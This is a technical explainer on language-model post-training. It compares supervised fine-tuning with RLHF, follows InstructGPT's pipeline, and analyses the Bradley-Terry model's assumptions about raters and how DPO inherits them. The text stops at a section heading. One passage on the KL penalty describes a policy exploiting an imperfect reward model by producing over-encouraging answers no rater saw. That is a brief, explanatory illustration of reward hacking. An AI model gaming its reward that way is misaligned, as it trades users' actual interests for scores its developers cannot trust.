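# Why language models are trained on human comparisons as well as demonstrations, and what the Bradley-Terry model assumes

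## Demonstrations, comparisons and the training steps that use them

A chat model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions and follow instructions. People supply two kinds of data for this stage. A *demonstration* is an example answer to a prompt, written or chosen by a person, which the model learns to imitate. A *comparison* is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. The person who chooses is called a *rater* (papers also say labeler or annotator). Training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The best-known way of training on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

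Developers usually run SFT first and RLHF after it. If people can write good answers, it isn't obvious why developers need comparisons rather than more demonstrations, since a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information and a written answer carries hundreds. Much of the argument over RLHF starts from this puzzle, and it is hard to follow without knowing what each training step computes.

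### Why a pretrained model continues text

In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

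Nothing in that objective teaches a model that questions should be answered. On the web, a question often appears in a list of other questions, and a pretrained model, or base model, reproduces the pattern. *RLHF Book* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" The book also includes real output from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the name George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a stray search query about plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, had the same fact but used it to answer the prompt, giving Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and then stopping.

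### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard reference for what happens next. It describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. One of its sample prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. The prompt was invented but modelled on what OpenAI's customers typed.

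A contractor begins by writing a good answer to it. The prompt and the answer together make one demonstration, and SFT adjusts the model to make such answers more probable, by minimizing

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the contractor's answer, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of its $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set of demonstrations $D_{\text{demo}}$. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the contractor's next token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections come where the contractor wrote tokens to which the model gave low probability. SFT uses the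 same formula as pretraining and changes only the text it is applied to.

The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. For a language model, the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Sampling from it several times therefore yields several different answers about careers. In the InstructGPT project, a rater ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so ranking is a quick way to collect many comparisons. But comparisons from the same ranking are not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model they were training on them overfitted after a single pass,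 so they processed all the comparisons from each prompt together instead.

That model is the *reward model*. To build it, the team removed the SFT model's final layer, which produces token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead, the reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training pushes the reward for the answer the rater preferred above the reward for the other, using a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry model. Because that loss depends only on differences between rewards, the zero point is arbitrary, and the team shifted the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

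Reinforcement learning comes last, and no person takes part in it. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the episode ends there. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes answers that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so, in small steps. The goal is to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{RL}},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

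The average now runs over prompts from $D_{\text{RL}}$ and answers that the policy wrote, whereas in SFT it ran over answers that people wrote. The first term in the brackets is the reward. The second subtracts $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model after SFT. Averaged over the policy's answers, this logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so the term is called the *KL penalty*. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as probable as it was after SFT loses $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23, from its reward.

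*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The second reason matters because the reward model only estimates what raters would choose, based on a limited sample of their choices. Suppose raters in that sample tended to pick career advice that included a line of encouragement. The reward model may then score three paragraphs of encouragement even higher, though no rater ever saw such an answer, and without the penalty the policy would learn to produce them. The penalty limits this effect but does not correct the reward model.

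InstructGPT's full objective had one more term, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi_\theta(z)]$, which rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text $z$, with weight $\gamma$. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.

### The people and the data behind InstructGPT

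Following a single prompt from start to finish simplifies one thing: the steps draw on separate sets of prompts.

| Step | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | OpenAI customers and contractors | a written answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | OpenAI customers and contractors | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | OpenAI customers | nothing |

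About 40 contractors hired by OpenAI through Upwork and Scale AI produced all the written answers and rankings. They had passed a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text. At the start they also had to write prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Over 96% of the data was in English, and nearly half of the customers' prompts in the reward-model set were requests to generate text.

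The contractors who ranked the answers had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could guess wrong. They prioritized helpfulness to the user when labeling the training data, but raters in the final evaluations were told to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because the largest reward models needed more compute and were unstable to train.

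The SFT stage also made some use of comparisons, although the pipeline diagram suggests the two were more separate. The team trained the model for 16 passes over the demonstrations. Judging by its loss on held-out demonstrations, the model was already overfitting after the first pass, but further passes improved both its reward-model scores and the raters' opinion of its answers. The team therefore picked the final SFT model by reward-model score. Because the reward model was trained on comparisons, the "demonstrations only" model that OpenAI used as a baseline for InstructGPT also had some help from them.

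The method came from outside language research. Christiano and colleagues (2017), by Lambert's account the primary reference for RLHF, had people choose between clips of an agent playing Atari games, trained a reward predictor on the choices, and trained the agent on the predicted reward. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied this to language models, for continuing text in a given style and for summarizing. Their summarizer mostly copied sentences from the source, which the raters liked but the researchers did not. Stiennon and colleagues kept the approach but changed how they worked with raters. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking the raters' choices against their own. They released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT by applying the same three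 steps to whatever customers asked for. In late 2022 it announced ChatGPT, which it said was trained with the same methods but slightly different data collection.

### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

In InstructGPT, the reward model was the only source of reward, but current pipelines also use other sources. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) divides post-training into SFT, which teaches form; preference tuning, which teaches taste; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program determines the reward by checking the answer, for instance by running unit tests on code or matching a final number.

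Wherever such a check exists, developers tend to prefer it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the method of choice for bringing out reasoning in language models. The developers of the Mellum 2 model did not use RLHF. Every prompt in their training data had a correct answer that a program could confirm, and according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), they did not want the noise of a learned reward model in the training signal. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise that is probably closer to the norm, with verifiable rewards for tasks that have an objective check and a learned reward model for prompts that don't.

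Hard-to-verify prompts include the request for career advice and most of what people ask for in ordinary conversation. For these, the alternative to a human rater is another model. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, already had a model do part of the comparing, guided by a written list of principles. DeepSeek has since gone further. Its R1 model of 2025, as Lambert describes the recipe, still had a last stage that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences. For V4, the company gave up reward models that output only a number, saying that they need extensive human annotation. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model now judges answers to hard-to-verify prompts itself by reasoning about them against a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and to write at the same time. DeepSeek still uses what it calls a "minimal set" of human annotation.

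Smaller developers can also rely on comparisons that others collected. For the RLHF stage in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, the developers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that includes human choices between answers. They did not train on those choices and instead used a publicly available reward model to score their policy's answers. *FLOORA* (2026), which describes a model for architectural layouts, still follows the older sequence, with additions. Its developers ran SFT on layouts that architects had edited, trained a reward model on preferences, and then ran reinforcement learning on a combination of the reward model's score and several programmatic checks. They had to rescale the score first because, unlike the checks, it has no upper or lower limit.

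The largest American companies publish less, but what they publish mentions human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists "preference selection" first among the tasks the company gives crowd workers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning, user feedback from thumbs buttons, and synthetic data from other models. For the newer Claude 5.5 models, Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub only that post-training aims for behavior in line with the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how the model should act. Google (2026) lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data in Gemini's post-training, in nearly the same words as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

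Disclosures of a line or two show that human choices still go into these models, but not how much those choices count compared with programmatic checks and AI judges. "Preference data" may also include choices made by a model. Still, it seems safe to say that human comparisons have shrunk from the center of post-training to one part of it, used where nobody can write down what a correct answer is. Google also lets its cloud customers tune Gemini models on comparisons they supply. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends training on pairs of answers for subjective preferences that are hard to capture "through supervised fine-tuning alone".

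### Two disagreements

That recommendation assumes that comparisons teach a model something that enough good demonstrations would not, which people in the field have argued about for years. In 2023 many developers outside the leading laboratories doubted it. Lambert recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common saying then, and thinks the evidence is now clearly against it. Developers also had a financial reason to doubt the value of comparisons, since Lambert estimates that a serious budget for preference data ran from $100,000 to $1 million. Even those who agree that comparisons help have not settled on an explanation. People may be able to recognize better answers than they can write, or the gain may come from training on the model's own answers, including bad ones, and have little to do with human judgment itself. The two explanations imply different choices about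 what data to buy.

The other disagreement is about how raters' choices are converted into scores. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues and of Ouyang and colleagues both use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of a rater choosing one answer over another equal the difference between the two answers' scores. Each answer gets one score, whoever is judging. The formula therefore treats a rater who wants blunt career advice and a rater who wants sympathy as the same person choosing a little inconsistently. Critics think this misrepresents raters and harms training, while defenders think it is a simplification that works.

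## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about raters

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single number, its score or reward $r$, and predicts from two such numbers how often a rater will choose answer A over answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that the rater chooses A over B, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. With a gap of 1, the rater chooses A about 2.72 ($e^1$) times as often as B.

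Score gaps add up along a chain of answers, so the odds multiply. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1 for each pair. The gap between A and C is then 2, the odds are $2.72 \times 2.72 = 7.39$ to 1, and under the model raters must choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A at a different rate, the model is wrong. This can't happen with a single pair of answers, because some gap will match any percentage. With three answers, there are three percentages but only two free gaps, so two of the percentages determine the third. With ten answers, nine free gaps determine all 45 percentages.

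Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Bradley came to it through taste tests, where there is no measuring instrument and tasters get tired. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a test of four versions of one product, with 372 choices in all. Tasters chose version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%, and the fitted scores give 83%. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but the fitted scores predict that tasters would choose version 3 about 62% of the time. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model for these data, and Bradley reports that it usually fitted well in food and consumer testing.

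### Hidden scores plus noise

The logistic curve follows from a simple account of how people judge, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone gave in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). When a person looks at the same handwriting specimen on several occasions, their impression of its quality fluctuates around a typical value. When comparing two specimens, they pick whichever seems better at that moment. In symbols, the rater perceives $u_A = r_A + \varepsilon_A$ and $u_B = r_B + \varepsilon_B$, where the $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise, and chooses A if $u_A > u_B$.

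The shape of the noise determines the formula. Bradley-Terry results if the two noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. To find the probability that A wins, take each value $u$ that the impression of A could have, multiply its density by the probability that the impression of B falls below $u$, and add up:

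$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u-r_A)}\exp\!\left(-e^{-(u-r_A)}\right)\exp\!\left(-e^{-(u-r_B)}\right)du$$

Substituting $s = e^{-u}$ leaves an integral that can be done by hand:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^\infty e^{r_A}\exp\!\left(-s\,(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})\right)ds = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Bradley and Terry wrote the model with a positive "worth" $w = e^r$ for each item, so that A wins with probability $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $w_A = e^{r_A}$ gives the logistic formula.

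Thurstone's own noise was Gaussian, the ordinary bell curve. His model gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho s_A s_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian curve, $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure how much the impression of each item fluctuates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. A rater in a generous mood, for instance, may see more merit than usual in both specimens. Thurstone set all the fluctuations equal only in the last and simplest of his five cases, which he recommended for "rather coarse scaling". The Bradley-Terry model has that simplification built in.

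In a picture that Hamilton and colleagues recount, the noise is Gaussian if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, and usually Gumbel if it is the strongest of them. In practice the choice hardly matters for most pairs. If both curves are scaled to give the better answer a 73% chance of winning at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 2 the Gaussian version gives 89% and Bradley-Terry 88%. The difference matters more for lopsided pairs. At a gap of 5, the worse answer wins about once in 1,000 comparisons under the Gaussian version and about once in 150 under Bradley-Terry.

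A third derivation doesn't assume noise. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed what is now called the choice axiom, that removing some options from a set leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If a rater offered three answers picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then under the axiom the same rater offered only A and B picks A $50/(50+30)$, or 62.5%, of the time. Using the original shares as the answers' worths gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues collect some two dozen derivations of the formula, from maximum entropy to sudden-death play-offs. Having so many helps explain why the formula is so popular, but it isn't evidence about raters, since each derivation starts from a premise that raters may not satisfy.

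### One rater who wavers, or many who do not

If the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer one answer, the other 27% in Thurstone's account reflects variation within one person, who would sometimes choose differently if asked again. But RLHF datasets contain choices from many people, so the 27% could equally be people who consistently prefer the other answer.

Thurstone distinguished a single observer who judges the same pair many times (his Case I) from a group in which each person judges each pair once (his Case II). He thought it safe to apply the same mathematics to a group as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" for or against particular elements of a specimen.

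The early RLHF papers did not say which of these they meant. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, reconstructed what they would have to assume under the usual interpretation, in which a developer draws an annotator at random from a population. It comes to three assumptions:

1. Every answer to a prompt has a true utility, which is a fixed number.
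2. Each annotator is deterministic. The annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total, so the same annotator always makes the same choice on the same pair.
3. The difference between an annotator's biases toward two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, independently for every pair of answers. This is possible if the biases themselves are independent Gumbel variables, because the difference of two such variables is logistic.

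The 73% now means that 73% of annotators prefer A and would choose it every time. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula also follows if the scores are fixed and all the randomness is in the act of comparing.

A 73% preference for one response could mean that each rater picks it 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always pick it. Both readings give the same probability for a single choice by a random rater. If someone asks the same rater twice, the rater would repeat the first choice only 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$) under the first reading, and always under the second. Researchers cannot tell which reading is right from a dataset with one choice per pair.

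The readings also give the scores different meanings. For a wavering individual, a large gap means the difference between the answers is easy to see, whereas for a crowd of steady raters it means only that most of them agree. If 99% of raters prefer the version of an answer without a typo, the gap is 4.6, even if none of them cares much. If 60% prefer one way of answering a message from someone in distress, the gap is 0.4, however strongly they feel.

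Recent theoretical work tends to treat the model's probabilities as describing disagreement across a population of raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), defines the probability of preferring one answer to another as the share of annotators who prefer it, and calls the Bradley-Terry model correctly specified when the logistic formula reproduces those shares. Real raters presumably waver in their own judgments as well as disagree with each other, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two.

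### Raters who break the assumptions

Raters can violate the model without being careless. Most of the cases below involve sensible people comparing answers to the career-advice prompt from InstructGPT.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, which has to capture everything about the answer that affects the rater's choice. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste as influences on that choice, along with the rater's culture and the interface. A rater who judges by tone when both answers are accurate, but by accuracy when one contains an error, is using two scales and can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. In Bradley's experience, when the model did not fit, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. The only answer with a joke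 might have that effect. The model also assumes that scores stay fixed, but Lambert points out that preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on how the question is framed.

The model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Suppose answer A has no flaws, B has one small flaw and C has two. A rater who barely minds one flaw but will not tolerate two might choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 99% of the time. Given the first two percentages, the model requires the third to be 88%. A rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button can have the opposite effect, choosing the better answer less often than the model predicts. At a gap of 5 the model predicts that the rater will choose the better answer 99.3% of the time, but slips do not become that rare when the choice is obvious.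 *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which brought the model into deep reinforcement learning, therefore assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of choosing the better answer at 95%, however wide the gap is.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the noise is equally large for every rater, prompt and answer. If a career counselor and a tired contractor have the same opinion of two answers, the counselor might still pick the better one 95% of the time and the contractor 60%. Fitting the model to each rater separately gives quality gaps of 2.9 and 0.4, because the model fixes the amount of noise and can explain more reliable choices only by a larger difference in quality. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* has an example in which people choose B over A and C over B equally often, 71% of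 the time. The gap between B and C is 1.5 times as wide as the gap between A and B, but impressions of the better specimens also fluctuate more. A Bradley-Terry fit would make the two gaps equal. Similarly, if raters are surer about arithmetic than about poems, the reward model will learn larger gaps for arithmetic, whether or not anyone cares more about it.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters share one reward, apart from noise. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper includes an example that breaks this assumption. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7. The pooled choices showed hardly any difference between the diets, and Bradley attributes the effect in the data to the judges' disagreement.

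Disagreement can also break the rule that odds multiply, even if every rater follows it. Suppose 70% of raters want blunt career advice and 30% want sympathy, and the three answers are blunt (A), mixed (B) and sympathetic (C). For the first group, A scores 2 points higher than B, and B scores 2 points higher than C. For the second group, the order is reversed, with the same gaps. Together, the raters choose A over B 65% of the time and B over C 65% of the time, so the model predicts that they choose A over C 78% of the time. The true figure is 69%. Fitting the model to these raters still produces scores, and Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealized setting these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule.

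The model assumes that the order of the answers doesn't affect which one a rater chooses. Many people favor the answer they read first. Bradley describes an extension of the model that multiplies the odds of the item shown first by a constant. If that constant is 1.5, raters choose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. When the answers' scores differ by 1, raters choose the better answer 80% of the time if it comes first and 64% if it comes second. Showing each order equally often gives an average of 72%, slightly below the correct 73%. Bradley notes that balancing the order never corrects the effect exactly.

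The model also assumes that a rater's preference between two answers doesn't depend on which other answers are on the screen, which is Luce's axiom again. But a rater who sees a 100-word answer and a 400-word answer may find the longer one wordy, then find it moderate once a 1,500-word answer is added. InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers at once, but the loss treated each pair as if the rater had seen only those two answers.

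Finally, the model does not allow ties, and neither does Thurstone's law. Forcing a choice does no harm if raters who see no difference choose at random, because their choices average out to 50%, which corresponds to equal scores. But if they always pick the longer answer, the reward model learns to reward length. Statisticians have extended the formula to allow ties. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, a difference has to pass a threshold before the judge reports a preference. Davidson's 1970 version makes ties most likely when the two scores are equal. In RLHF, Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a choice for each. They discarded pairs that people marked as impossible to compare. According to Lambert, some rating interfaces have a tie option and others, such as the 8-point scale of Anthropic's early Claude research, do not. Almost all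 developers then reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", so slight and strong preferences get the same label in training.

### From choices to a loss

The formula runs from scores to choices, and training has to run the other way. A reward model is a network $r_\phi(x,y)$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$. Suppose a rater who read prompt $x$ chose answer $y_w$ (the winner) and rejected $y_l$ (the loser). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that choice is $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and the natural estimate of $\phi$ is the one that makes the product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

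$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{comp}}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

This average over the set of comparisons $D_{\text{comp}}$ is the standard loss for reward models, including InstructGPT's. The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the network scores both answers equally, 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer lower by 1. The rate at which the loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises equals the probability that the network gave to the other answer, so pairs that the network already gets right by a wide margin have almost no influence on training.

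Pairs that the model gets badly wrong have a lot of influence. A single misclick on a pair whose scores differ by 5 adds 5.0 to the loss, about as much as 16 correctly ordered pairs whose scores differ by 1, and pulls the two scores toward each other. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any misclick to 3.0.

### Why the scores have no fixed zero

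The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to the career-advice prompt changes none of those differences, so comparisons cannot show whether the scores should be around 0 or around 100. The added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy.

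A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. A developer also can't pick a cutoff score above which answers are good enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley-Terry reward models for this and proposes also training on labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad". The overall level of a trained network's scores on a prompt depends on the network's initial weights and how it generalizes, because raters' choices don't constrain that level.

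### Scoring answers that raters compared once or never

Most answers in an RLHF dataset are compared with only one other answer, whereas chess players face many opponents. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, which are then ranked by Bradley-Terry scores. At the time of their paper, the site had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modeling, $N$ answers typically come with only $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each answer takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

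With so little data, separate scores would be meaningless. If A beat B in their only comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite. The classical theory avoids this by requiring that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

Reward models get around the problem by computing each answer's score from its text instead of fitting a separate score for every answer. Answers with similar features get similar scores, so each comparison provides information about thousands of other answers. Statisticians had this idea in the 1970s, when they began to predict a team's strength from facts about the team. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features.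 Suppose that, across many prompts, raters choose an answer with a concrete plan 73% of the time over an otherwise similar answer without one. The feature "has a plan" then gets a weight of 1, so any new answer with a plan gains one point, even though no rater has seen it.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can do the same if the true reward varies smoothly with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the answer. Given enough comparisons, the network's estimates of the score gaps converge to the true gaps over most of the embedding space. The estimates are least reliable when raters are nearly unanimous, because a small error in the estimated percentage then becomes a large error in the gap. Moving from 99% to 99.9%, for example, raises the gap from 4.6 to 6.9. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers of similar quality.

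The proof shows that sparse data is no obstacle in principle, but it assumes that raters fit the model and that new answers resemble those the raters compared. Reinforcement learning makes the second assumption less likely to hold, because it changes the kind of answers the policy writes. Sun and colleagues also argue that training may need only the order of the scores, in which case the exact gaps between them would matter less.

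### From the reward to the best policy

Whether errors in the gaps matter depends on what training does with them. For any reward, one can write down the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into

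$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. RLHF therefore takes the starting probability of every answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Developers cannot compute this directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, so they use PPO to approximate it.

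Suppose two answers are equally likely under the SFT model and their scores differ by 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the best policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.72 times as often as the other, which matches the odds with which raters chose it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the policy almost never writes the other answer, even though 27% of raters preferred it. At that setting, an error of 0.2 in the score gap changes the ratio by a factor of more than 7. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

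### How DPO inherits the assumption

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its inventors, Rafailov and colleagues, obtained it by reading the equation for $\pi^*$ backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It is one of those constants that comparisons cannot detect, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting it into the reward-model loss, with the policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

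$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{comp}}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

An answer's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. At the start of training, the policy equals the SFT model, so every score is 0 and every predicted choice is 50-50. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap between their scores is $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or 0.14, which gives a 53% predicted probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer. To represent a 73% preference, training has to increase the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of 22,000, the same as in RLHF.

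DPO removes the reward model but keeps the logistic function, and with it every assumption about raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) identifies two approximations in standard RLHF. It turns pairwise preferences into a score for each answer, and it relies on a reward model to score answers unlike those in its training data. DPO eliminates only the second.

Unanimous choices can cause more trouble in DPO than in RLHF. If raters always choose A over B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows. In DPO that gap is the policy's own log-probability ratio, so minimizing the loss can drive B's probability toward zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant that Raheja and Pochhi describe, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap.

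$Z(x)$ cancels in any model of choice that uses only differences between scores, so Thurstone's Gaussian curve could replace the logistic one. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version for full rankings, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) covers raters who see no difference.

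## The case that comparisons teach what demonstrations cannot

SFT and RLHF adjust the same network, so if comparisons help, they must either carry information that demonstrations lack or avoid an error that imitation causes. Supporters of comparisons have argued for both.

### Trivial errors and serious ones

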